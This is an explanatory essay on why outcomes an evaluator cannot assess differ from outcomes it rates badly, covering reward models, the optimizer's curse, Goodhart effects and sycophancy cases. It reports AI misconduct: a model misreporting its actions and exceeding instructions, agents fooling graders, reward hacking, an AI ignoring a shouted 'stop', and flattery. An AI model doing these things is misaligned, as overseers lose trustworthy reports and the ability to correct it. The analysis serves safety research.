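# Why outcomes an evaluator cannot assess differ from outcomes it rates badly

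## What a rating says and when it says nothing

Developers usually train or select AI systems with the help of an evaluator, meaning anything that rates the outcomes a system produces. An outcome may be an essay, an answer to a question or a finished errand, and its rating is the evaluator's score or verdict. An evaluator can be a person who compares two chatbot answers, a panel of such people, or a language model prompted to grade another model's work (a language-model judge).

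A system that learns from ratings can fail in two ways. It can produce a bad outcome that the evaluator correctly rates as bad, as when a teacher gives a poor essay 3 out of 10. It can also produce an outcome whose rating carries no information about quality. Suppose a student writes in Hungarian, and the teacher, who reads no Hungarian, marks the essay anyway. The mark might again be 3, or it might be 9 because the handwriting is neat. The difference between these failures is hard to miss with a human teacher, but much easier to miss when the evaluator is a neural network that returns a number for any input.

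Calling a rating wrong requires comparing it with a better-informed verdict, called the reference judgement. This could be the verdict of a second teacher who does read Hungarian, or a biopsy result used to check a doctor's reading of a scan. The reference judgement can itself be mistaken. The error of a rating is the gap between the rating and the reference judgement.

### Ratings learned from preferences

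Much of this vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed that games come with a score but most useful work, such as answering email, does not. They proposed learning the score from a user's feedback and then training a policy to maximize the learned score. They define a policy as a mapping from everything the system has done and observed so far to a probability distribution over its next action. Less formally, the policy is the system whose outputs the evaluator rates.

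The learned score is a reward model. Today it is usually a neural network trained on pairwise preferences: people see two outputs, A and B, and pick the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into numbers, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the rating. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points to 95%.

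This formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 to every rating changes nothing, and a single score of 4.2 has no meaning until someone puts it on the same scale as the reference judgement. If people split evenly between A and B, the model learns to rate A and B equally. It does so whether the outputs are equally good or nobody could tell which was better and everyone guessed, because the training data is identical in both cases.

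The scheme depends on an assumption Leike and colleagues stated openly, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They did not think this held everywhere, and they expected to reach domains too complex for people to evaluate directly. They also noted that keeping the reward model separate from the policy lets one ask separately whether each matches what the user wants. A policy that scores badly under a sound reward model needs more training, but if the reward model is unsound, more training may only make things worse.

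### When the cases change

Every evaluator is trained on some cases and then used on others. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build or test an evaluator and the cases it now rates. A single case is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training cases.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, collects real examples of shift. Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from a single hospital, and the networks did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the original hospital. US accident investigators found that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. Shift can also be deliberate. A jailbreak is an input that someone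 crafts to get past a language model's refusals, and it is chosen because the safety training did not cover it.

Whether a case is OOD depends on where it came from, which doesn't determine whether its rating is wrong. An X-ray from a hospital across town is OOD for the single-hospital network, but the network may still read it correctly. Errors also occur on the training distribution. Plaut acknowledges that some problems are present throughout training but go unnoticed because they are rare or because nobody tested for them.

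Plaut argues that even very good training cannot ensure that an evaluator always extends its lessons correctly to new cases. In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on a work surface that never holds anything except mugs and ingredients. Then, in somebody's kitchen, there is a vase on the surface. Everything in the robot's training is compatible with breaking the vase being bad, good or neutral.

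The same argument applies to a reward model, where it is easy to put in symbols. Suppose people compare pairs of clean-counter runs, and from their choices the model learns a score c(x) for each run x, with full mugs above half-full ones and dry counters above wet ones. Let v(x) be 1 if the robot breaks a vase during the run and 0 otherwise. Now consider the family of rating functions

r(x) = c(x) + k·v(x).

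The function rates a broken vase as very bad if k is −8, neutral if k is 0, and very good if k is +8. Since v(x) is 0 in every training run, changing k does not change the rating of any run, so all these functions fit the preferences equally well. More clean-counter comparisons would not help determine k. The finished network behaves as if k had a particular value, but that value depends on things like the network's architecture and starting weights, which nobody chose with vases in mind.

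No training set covers every situation, and new ones keep arising after training. A modern evaluator built on a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about vases and will probably rate a broken one low. Plaut concedes that putting vases in the training data could fix this particular example. But the owner may have been meaning to throw this vase out, and an evaluator can't learn that from any amount of text about vases in general.

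The same ambiguity arose in an experiment with CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues, whose work Plaut describes, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and by the end of training it collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the coin was moved to random places, the agent jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall, still skillfully clearing gaps and avoiding enemies. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand wall" had earned the same reward throughout training, so a high training score was not evidence for one goal over the other.

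### The evaluator's range

What one wants to know about an evaluator, then, is the kinds of case on which its ratings deserve belief. To make this exact, put ratings r(x) and reference judgements g(x) on a common scale and choose a tolerance ε, the largest average error one is willing to live with. A type of case T belongs to the evaluator's range if

the average of |r(x) − g(x)| over cases x of type T is at most ε.

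The bars mean that only the size of each error counts, so ratings that are too high cannot cancel ratings that are too low. The tolerance is chosen to suit the use. Errors that would rule out an evaluator for checking drug doses can be acceptable when it picks the nicer of two birthday poems.

The definition refers to types because a single rating cannot be reliable on its own. A clock that is always five minutes slow is never exactly right, but it is more reliable than a clock that stopped at three o'clock, which is right twice a day. The slow clock's average error is five minutes, while the stopped clock's, on a twelve-hour dial, is three hours. Someone who looks at the stopped clock at three in the afternoon reads the correct time but learns nothing from it, because the hands were in the same place at noon.

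If "moments when it is three o'clock" counted as a type, the definition would make the stopped clock perfectly reliable on that type. So we have to specify types by features that are visible before the reference judgement comes in, such as the language of an essay, the hospital that took the X-ray, or the presence of a vase. This rules out types like "cases that the evaluator happens to rate correctly".

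No formula determines how finely to divide cases into types. Suppose the tolerance is an average error of 1 point on a ten-point scale. An evaluator has an average error of 0.5 on familiar cases, which make up 90% of the total, and 4 on unfamiliar ones, which make up the other 10%. Its overall average error is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.85, so it passes. If the two types are assessed separately, it fails by a wide margin on the unfamiliar cases. But if the types are so narrow that each contains a single case, the evaluator can be right about a type by chance, as a stopped clock can be right about the time.

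A low-rated outcome is one inside the evaluator's range that the evaluator rates badly. An unassessable outcome is one outside that range, *whatever rating it receives*. Whether an outcome is unassessable depends on the evaluator. One teacher can't assess the Hungarian essay, but a colleague can do so easily. There may also be outcomes that nobody can yet judge.

The coffee robot example includes both kinds of outcome. The numbers in the table are invented. The evaluator is a reward model trained on clean-counter runs, and the reference judgement is that of the owner, who likes the vase. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and the tolerance is 1.

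| Outcome | Rating | Reference judgement | Error | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear counter, good coffee | 9 | 9 | 0 | In range, rated high |
| Clear counter, coffee spilled | 2 | 3 | 1 | Low-rated |
| Good coffee, vase smashed on the way | 9 | 2 | 7 | Unassessable, rated high |
| Coffee spilled, vase smashed | 2 | 1 | 1 | Unassessable, rated low |
| Robot moves the vase to safety first, coffee arrives late | 3 | 8 | 5 | Unassessable, rated low, in fact good |
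| Good coffee, vase untouched | 9 | 9 | 0 | Unassessable, rated high, in fact good |

The average error on the two clear-counter runs is 0.5, which is within the tolerance. On the four runs with a vase it is 3.25, so all four lie outside the range. This includes the run with spilled coffee and a smashed vase, where the rating is off by only one point, and the run in the last row, where it is exactly right. The reward model takes no account of vases, so the accuracy of those two ratings is a coincidence.

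Some outcomes that an evaluator cannot assess are better than anything it was looking for. Leike and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. They discuss it alongside systems that exploit a bug in their simulator. An evaluator that gives low ratings to everything unexpected will reject brilliant moves like this along with the exploits.

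### Why one number is not enough

Suppose the evaluator can return only a number between 0 and 10. Every number on that scale already stands for a degree of quality, so none is free to signal that the evaluator has no valid verdict. If it returned 0 in such cases, a policy that receives only the number would learn to avoid moving the vase, which the evaluator cannot assess, as firmly as spilling the coffee, which it rates badly. If it returned 5, an unassessed outcome would count the same as one that the evaluator had assessed and found mediocre. A high number would be worse still, because training would push the policy towards the unassessed outcome.

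If a robot must act at once and cannot find out more, the expected value of each outcome, given everything the evaluator has to go on, settles what it should do. If the robot can ask first, it also matters how far the true value might lie from the expected value, and a single rating leaves that out. Suppose the shortest path to the mug goes through a vase, and smashing it, compared with going round, is worth −8, 0 or +8 with equal probability. The expected value is 0, the same as for a worthless jar that everybody agrees is neutral. Now suppose the robot can ask the owner, but asking subtracts 1 from the total value. Asking about the jar gains nothing and loses the 1. Asking about the vase lets the robot smash it only in the one case in three where that is worth 8, for an average of about 2.7, or 1.7 after subtracting the 1. The robot should therefore ask about the vase but not the jar, even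 though both have the same expected value.

An evaluator's report therefore needs at least two entries, the rating and some indication of whether the case is one the evaluator can assess. A confidence score from the same evaluator can't be taken on trust as the second entry, because an evaluator that misjudges vases may also misjudge how well it judges them. Plaut makes the related point that using one AI system to supervise another brings back the original problem if the supervisor generalises wrongly.

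Low-rated and unassessable outcomes also call for different fixes. The evaluator has already assessed a low-rated outcome, so the remaining work is to improve the policy. When the evaluator can't assess an outcome, training on the rating pushes the policy in a direction nobody has checked, so the outcome needs a better assessment.

### Two cases from 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved on "model laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization, or on how it tells users about the work it has done. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported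 more deception than in the model's predecessor, including cases where the model did not accurately disclose its actions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model would go beyond its original instructions without checking back.

This is a bad rating. The model did poorly on named points in the tests, and the company acted on the results. There is also some reason to think the tests could assess the model's behavior, since finding that a model misreports its own actions requires a record of those actions that does not depend on the model's account. OpenAI's announcement gave no error rates for the tests, so outsiders have to take their accuracy partly on trust, but nothing in Jain's account suggests that the testers were unable to tell how the model behaved.

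In the other case, the rating was good. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as "low". METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, though it made no redactions.

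Mowshowitz (2026) summed up the result in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". These positions are consistent because the evaluator here is Anthropic's own assessment procedure, and one can accept its rating while questioning the procedure, just as one can agree that it is three o'clock without trusting a stopped clock. OpenAI's finding about GPT-6.1 Astra was a judgment of a model, while METR criticized a method of assessment. Such criticism limits how much a reader can learn from the rating "low", even if the rating is correct.

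Anthropic's rating had gone up since its previous report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company attributed the increase to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, while adding that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The article concluded that the change reflected uncertainty and no new evidence. That may be slightly too simple, since a disclosed incident is itself some evidence. Still, a reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks its models have become more dangerous or has become less sure of its arguments that they are safe.

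An evaluator can report its verdict separately from what its tests could not establish. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that Anthropic's report covers, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what it could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR judged that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also stated that these tasks had failed to put an upper bound on the model's capabilities, and that getting a bound from testing alone would take more hard tasks than it had ready.

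## Why selecting for high ratings leads to outcomes the evaluator cannot assess

Training on ratings by itself makes low-rated outcomes rarer. If the coffee robot loses points for every spill, it will learn to spill less. Best-of-n, a simpler method that draws n outputs and keeps the highest-rated one, has the same effect, since a run that spills coffee and gets a rating of 2 will almost never be the best of ten.

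When an evaluator cannot assess an outcome, the result of selection depends on which way the evaluator errs. Suppose a reward model does not account for vases, and it overrates half of the runs that contain one and underrates the other half, so that its errors average out to zero. Selection discards the underrated runs, such as one where the robot moves the vase to safety and the coffee comes late, and keeps the overrated ones, such as one where the coffee is good but the vase is smashed. The runs that remain are therefore overrated on average.

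Decision analysts call a version of this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as the tendency to overestimate whichever option one has chosen from an uncertain set, and refers to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. The curse is fairly mild when all the estimates are about equally noisy, but much worse when some are far noisier than others, as an example in Yudkowsky's *Goodhart’s Curse* shows. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average. Yet someone who takes the action with the highest estimate will get one of the bad five about nine times in ten. The best of the good estimates is usually around $12, and the bad actions' estimates vary so widely that at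 least one of the five will probably be higher.

### How a rare type of case comes to win

Half of the options in that example were bad. A much smaller share is enough if there are more candidates to choose from.

Suppose the evaluator can assess 99% of candidates and rates each of these correctly. Their true values (the reference judgements) follow a standard normal distribution, so they average 0 and about two thirds lie between −1 and 1. The evaluator cannot assess the other 1%. Their true values also average 0, but their ratings are independent of those values, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. We then draw some candidates at random and pick the one with the highest rating.

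| Candidates drawn | Chance that the winner is unassessable | Winner's average rating | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 18% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 7.5 | 0.0 |

Choosing the highest-rated candidate gives a better result with 100 candidates than with 10, but with 1,000 the result is worse than with 10, and with 10,000 it is about as good as a random pick. The highest rating rises the whole time, so anyone who watches only the rating will think the search is going well.

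The evaluator itself does not change as the search widens. Larger draws just reach ratings that assessable candidates almost never get. Only about one assessable candidate in 3.5 million has a rating above 5, against one unassessable candidate in 21. To get the proportions at a given rating x, divide the heights of the two bell curves, each weighted by its share of the candidates:

unassessable : assessable = (0.01 × ⅓ × e^(−x²/18)) : (0.99 × e^(−x²/2)) = e^(4x²/9) : 297.

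So candidates the evaluator cannot assess make up 2% of those rated 2, 16% of those rated 3, 80% of those rated 4 and 99.6% of those rated 5.

This evaluator would appear excellent in a test on randomly chosen candidates. If the true values of the unassessable candidates also have a standard deviation of 1, ratings and true values correlate at about 0.95, and the average error is about 0.025. The average error among unassessable candidates is about 2.5, but they are too rare to affect the overall average much.

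*Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse*, an essay with simulations, reports the same reversal. When the noise varied from place to place, taking more samples lowered the average value of the pick and eventually made it worse than a random choice. The average in the table stops at zero because unassessable candidates are no worse on average than the rest. If their true values averaged −2, the winner among 1,000 would average about −0.7. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a more general result, published by Denrell and Liu in 2012, that if the reliability of assessments varies enough between options, the option that looks best can be *predictably* the wrong choice.

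The effect depends on how the evaluator rates candidates it cannot assess. If it rated them all −5, none would win, not even the good ones. The effect also disappears if its ratings of them vary less. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, unassessable candidates win only 1% of the time, which matches their share of the candidates, and the winner among 1,000 has an average true value of 3.2. With a standard deviation of 0.5, they almost never win. Real differences in quality can also outweigh the rating errors. If a few assessable candidates had a true value of 15, they would beat nearly all the others, and picking the highest-rated candidate would be the right choice.

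In other respects, the example probably understates the problem. Normally distributed errors are seldom enormous, and with heavier-tailed errors the overrated cases would dominate sooner. The example also draws candidates at random, whereas training adjusts a policy step by step in whatever direction raises the rating. *Goodhart's Curse* points out that this process also follows upward errors, even though nobody lists the options. As the policy changes, the share of its outputs that the evaluator can't assess may rise well above 1%.

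### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Scott Garrabrant pointed out that this covers at least four different mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of each. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, can arise from selection alone. They differ in roughly the way that cases inside an evaluator's range differ from cases outside it.

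In the regressional kind, the rating equals the true value plus noise, so a high rating is partly quality and partly luck. If the true values and the noise are both standard normal, a candidate with a rating of 4 has an expected true value of 2. The rating is too high, but the candidate with the highest rating is still the best choice, and searching through more candidates still helps. The winner's average true value is about 1.1 with 10 candidates, 1.8 with 100 and 2.3 with 1,000. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. Halving the ratings corrects for it in this example without changing which candidate wins.

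In the extremal kind, selection leads to cases where the old relation between rating and value no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. One is model insufficiency, where the learned relation is roughly right for ordinary cases but too simple elsewhere. Suppose the quality of an essay is L − 0.05L², where L is its length in hundreds of words. On essays of 100 to 200 words, the simpler formula 0.9L is never off by more than 0.05. For an essay of 2,000 words, it gives 18, but the true quality is zero. A system that writes whatever the formula rates highest will write very long essays.

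The other is a change in regime. The evaluator may have learned the correct relation for everything it has seen, but a different relation holds beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another way above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the air that the surface affects directly. An instrument can also have a boundary, if it reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

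The two cases require different data. In the essay example, the same formula holds throughout, so sufficiently precise measurements between 100 and 200 words would in principle reveal the curve. When the regime changes, measurements taken before the change do not help, however precise they are. The vase is an example of a regime change, since more runs with a clean counter would not show how bad it is to break a vase.

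The example with the 1% has features of both the regressional and the extremal kind. Each error is just noise, but the noise is so much wider for one type of case that rating and value are almost perfectly related up to a rating of 2 and almost unrelated by 5. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the kinds often occur together.

Causal Goodhart effects arise when someone acts on a measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. For example, a teacher who changes the marks in the register raises them without improving what students have learned. Adversarial effects require another agent with its own aims. In the standard example, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it.

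Selecting for high scores on an imperfect measure does not always lead to bad outcomes. In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues built small simulated worlds (grids, trees and random networks of states) and drew pairs of reward functions at random. They used one function as the true reward and blended the other with it to make proxies. As they optimised each proxy harder, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of their experiments.

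The paper's explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point in a many-sided solid, with coordinates that record how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each reward function is a direction in that space. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90° apart, optimizing the proxy raises both rewards at first. Then the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, which may lower the true reward. Each new face brings another such risk, which is smaller when the two directions are close. The true reward can fall because optimization uses up the improvements that both rewards share and leaves trades of one against the other, even though the proxy is as accurate as it was at the start. The 19.3% figure shows that a fall is neither a fluke nor a certainty, but because the rewards were random, it doesn't estimate how often a trained reward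 model goes wrong.

### Agents that aim at the rating

A capable agent could deliberately seek high ratings. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that nobody should build an agent with that aim. Turner described an actor that proposes plans and a grader that rates them, for example by how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor aims only for a high grade, a plan that fools the grader meets that aim as well as a plan that makes diamonds. An actor that gets better at earning high grades therefore also gets better at finding the grader's mistakes.

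Turner illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She can make him care about working hard or about how highly she would rate his plans. At first, both versions of the boy behave the same. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym. The boy who cares about ratings starts to spend time there. As he gets cleverer, he finds bigger flaws in her judgement, until he hardly works at all. The boy who cares about working hard can also make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for them.

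Turner's argument applies only to agents whose main goal is the grade itself. Turner did not object to using a grader in training, since an agent that learns from ratings need not end up wanting ratings, or to someone thinking of five things to do with a brother and picking the one that sounds most fun. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar ability, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

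Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that this danger is real but doubted that the alternative avoids it, because someone still has to instil the right values in the agent using people's judgements of what is good. Suppose the agent puts a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, and its trainers reward it because they think the diamond is real. They have then taught it to value pictures of diamonds, which it will pursue as hard as it can without needing to trick any grader. Shah thinks both designs share a deeper problem, which is how to judge an agent's plans accurately, and that solving it would make either design work. For instance, a good grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

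Charles Foster answered that the designs are still not equally hard to get right. An agent that aims at grades must care about the grader's output, and the grader must withstand anything the agent can think of. An agent that cares about diamonds only has to have the right idea of a diamond and care about it. Shah accepted this as a sensible rule of thumb, but it is no longer a reason to prefer the second design if the work needed to instil the right values would also produce a good enough grader. Their final views were fairly close. Foster still found agents with values of their own more promising, but granted that this wasn't obvious.

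Steven Byrnes thought the real problem was using *simple* graders that never update to judge an enormous space of plans. A grader that compared each plan with a billion stored patterns could lose a few of them and still work. Byrnes also pointed out that when an agent values diamonds directly, it values them as it understands them. If its understanding differs from the programmer's, the programmer will see an exploited loophole where the agent sees an ingenious way to make diamonds. Wei Dai added that people don't search through all possible plans either, yet they still join cults and talk themselves into crazy ideologies. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner conceded that such ideas may be more common than the argument had allowed.

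These arguments all rest on thought experiments, so they cannot show how likely either failure is. Turner's argument does show that aiming at the rating makes the selection problem worse. In the table, it takes around a thousand blind draws for the overrated 1% to dominate, whereas an agent that understood the evaluator could go straight to a case the evaluator overrates. The replies show that an evaluator's range matters even if the finished agent has other goals, because the agent's rewards in training came from an evaluator, and some of them may have been for outcomes the evaluator could not assess.

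### Is an unassessable outcome just one with wide error bars?

One might object that outcomes the evaluator cannot assess don't need a separate category, because they are outcomes whose value is very uncertain. On this view, the evaluator should attach wide error bars to their value, and whoever chooses should discount their ratings accordingly and go by expected value as usual.

In the example with the 1%, this works perfectly. Someone who knows the share of unassessable candidates and the spread of their ratings can work out the expected true value for each rating. It is almost 2 for a rating of 2, about 2.5 for a rating of 3, only 0.8 for a rating of 4, and practically nothing for a rating of 5. It peaks at a rating of about 2.9. Choosing by expected value among 1,000 candidates gives an average true value of about 2.5, compared with 0.8 for picking the highest rating, and nobody has to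 label any candidate unassessable. The *AISC team report*, from a group that studied toy versions of the problem, says that maximising expected utility is always optimal if one's beliefs about the true utility function are well calibrated. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, goes further and grants that maximising expected value removes every kind of Goodhart effect if the probabilities are objectively right.

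But the person in the example was told the 1% and the standard deviation of 3. In practice someone has to estimate these figures, and the obvious source is the evaluator whose judgement is in doubt. Suppose the evaluator puts wide error bars on nine in ten of the unassessable candidates, which then drop out, and is confident about the rest. One candidate in 1,000 is then both unassessable and confidently rated. The winner is one of these about 13% of the time in a draw of 1,000, 63% in a draw of 10,000, and more than 99% in a draw of 100,000. Error bars that catch 90% of the unassessable candidates therefore let one search roughly ten times as many candidates before the winner is just as likely to be unassessable.

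That calculation assumes the evaluator misses cases at random, which is probably optimistic. The ratings and the error bars usually come from the same training, so they are likely to go wrong on the same cases. *Goodhart’s Curse* argues that the standard Bayesian remedy, which is to be more sceptical of very high estimates, relies on correct estimates of the noise, and that a wide enough search will find the places where those noise estimates are badly wrong.

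Error bars can also shrink for the wrong reason. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose designers define human values by some formula about human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it is unsure what the formula implies and treats a shout of "stop" as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that, by the formula, the best action is to give everyone heroin. It is now rightly certain what the formula implies, so it has no reason to listen to the shouting. But the formula misstated what people value, and the AI's error bars never accounted for that mistake.

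Demski argues that making the uncertainty very broad gives little protection, even if it ensures that the truth is somewhere among the possibilities. Suppose the correct account of what people want has a weight of 0.4 and a mistaken one has 0.6. A moderate plan scores 5 on both, so its expected value is 5. Another plan scores 0 on the correct account and 10 on the mistaken one, and wins with an expected value of 6. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, answered that human values probably drop steeply when something important is missing. If the second plan scored −100 on the correct account, it would lose by a wide margin. That is a fair answer, but it relies on further knowledge about values, which someone has to get right. The possibilities may also not include a correct account, in which case the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning no longer apply. *Goodhart’s Curse*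 notes that an AI cautious enough to avoid every such mistake might never act, and that its programmers would be tempted to switch the caution off wherever things looked safe.

Checking the error bars against experience helps with regressional error. If outcomes rated 3 have repeatedly turned out to be worth 2, the evaluator can correct the ratings. Demski points out that this gives no assurance about the extreme ratings that an intensive search produces, because hardly anyone has seen enough of them to learn what they are worth.

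Demski is inclined to think that uncertainty, however carefully expressed, justifies only a limited amount of optimisation. One way to limit it is quantilization, choosing at random from the top few per cent of options. In the example with 1,000 candidates, a random pick from the ten with the highest ratings has an average true value of about 2.2, compared with 0.8 from always taking the highest-rated candidate and 2.5 for someone who knows exactly how the evaluator fails.

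## Telling which of the two failures has occurred

Heavy selection makes it likely that some of the cases an evaluator rates highest are ones it can't assess, but this doesn't show what happened in any one case. When a vase lies in pieces on the kitchen floor, the evaluator may have given the run a low rating and the robot went ahead anyway, or the evaluator may have been unable to assess the run, so its rating was meaningless. Telling these apart takes a few steps, and it helps to take them in order.

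Someone first has to decide whose verdict counts as the reference judgement and get that verdict before looking at the rating. A person who already knows that the reward model gave the run a 9 will be tempted to find something to like in it. For the coffee robot, the reference judgement is the owner's verdict of 2 out of 10.

The next step is to recover the rating the evaluator originally gave. Running the evaluator again is a poor substitute, because developers retrain reward models and reword the prompts of language-model judges, so the current version might reject an outcome that an earlier one approved. If several evaluators were used, each needs its own diagnosis.

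If the rating was low, something else must explain why the system reached the outcome anyway. The policy may need more training, the rating may have arrived after the robot had acted, all ten candidates in a best-of-ten draw may have been bad, or a person may have overridden the rating. None of these calls for a new evaluator. But a low rating can also be luck, like the 2 for the run with spilled coffee and a smashed vase. One can check by rating a run in which the vase breaks but the coffee doesn't spill. If that run gets a 9, the evaluator was not responding to the vase.

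If the rating was not low, the evaluator either made an ordinary error or met a case outside its range, and a single case seldom settles which. Suppose an evaluator rates 10,000 outcomes. On 9,900 of them its errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, so the average error is 1, just within the tolerance. On the other 100, which it can't assess, the standard deviation is 4. About 160 of the ordinary outcomes will have an error of 3 points or more, against about 45 of the unassessable ones. An error of that size is therefore more likely to be ordinary noise. Errors of 5 points or more are another matter: fewer than one ordinary outcome will have one, against about 21 of the unassessable ones. (Real errors often have heavier tails than a normal curve, which would weaken this second inference.)

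A better test is to collect fresh cases of the same type and compare their ratings with reference judgements, although noise in those judgements inflates the apparent error. The sample must exclude the original case, which attracted attention because its rating was wrong. With the numbers above, twenty fresh cases are plenty, because their average error will be around 1 if the type is within range and around 3.2 if it isn't, give or take a few tenths of a point.

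Deciding what counts as the same type takes more thought, because the investigator has to guess which feature mattered (the vase, the unfamiliar kitchen or the poor light) and vary one at a time. If the large errors persist in the new kitchen without the vase, the vase did not cause them.

### Five reasons an evaluator cannot assess a case

Once the ratings have failed on a whole type of case, the remedy depends on the cause.

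The simplest cause is missing information. The robot's camera, for example, may never have shown the vase. An evaluator can be tested for this by giving it the information and asking for a new rating. If the teacher gets a good translation of the Hungarian essay and the new mark matches the Hungarian-speaking colleague's, the teacher lacked only the language. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has worked on an awkward version of this problem, in which the AI that makes a plan implicitly understands one of the plan's consequences, but the AI that supervises it doesn't use that knowledge.

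An evaluator can also have all the relevant information and still be extrapolating beyond its training. The vase is visible, but the training data didn't determine how much breaking it matters. To test for this, the owner can label fifty runs with a vase, half for training the evaluator and half for measuring its error afterwards. If the error falls within the tolerance, extrapolation was the cause.

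More labels don't help when the people who would supply them no longer know how to apply the concept. For most of history, heartbeat, breathing and brain function failed within minutes of one another, so it didn't matter which of them "dead" referred to. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart for an hour while a machine pumped the blood, and ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. The test for this kind of failure is to give well-informed judges cases that have one of the old features without the others. If the judges agreed about the old cases but now split according to the feature each goes by, the concept no longer applies. Wei Dai has suggested that human values in general have this weakness. On this view, values apply to people's mental models of a situation and only through those to the world, so in a sufficiently alien situation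 people may have no model for their values to apply to.

Sometimes the outcome alters the judgement of the person who rates it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured this effect using hypothetical conflicts between people. Participants rated sycophantic replies, which flatter or agree with the user too readily, 0.6 points higher in quality than other replies, and were more inclined to come back for advice. They also became surer that they had been in the right, by 2.1 points from a baseline of about 3.5, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.3 points from about 5.1. Someone newly convinced that they were right will naturally think well of a reply that agreed with them. An evaluator can test for this by comparing their ratings with those of people the outcome has not affected, such as a third party who reads the transcript, or with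 the same people's views some weeks later. A difference does not prove there is a problem, because good advice changes people's minds too, so the evaluator also has to check whether they learned something true.

Finally, there may be no settled standard, so that more than one rating is reasonable even when the judges know the facts, the case is of a familiar kind and nothing has swayed them. Whether "you play like my grandmother" is a toxic comment may depend on who says it to whom, and on how much teasing the word "toxic" should cover. The test is to let each judge mark every rating they could defend and count how many judges mark more than one. This disagreement shows up on ordinary cases as well as new ones, unlike the trouble with "dead".

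### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI has described one failure in enough detail to try the procedure on it. On Friday, April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

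The company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, can serve as the reference judgement. It explicitly discourages sycophancy, so by that standard the update was bad.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations of things such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness generally looked fine before launch, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI had not made its ongoing research on related matters, such as emotional reliance, part of that process. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and launched.

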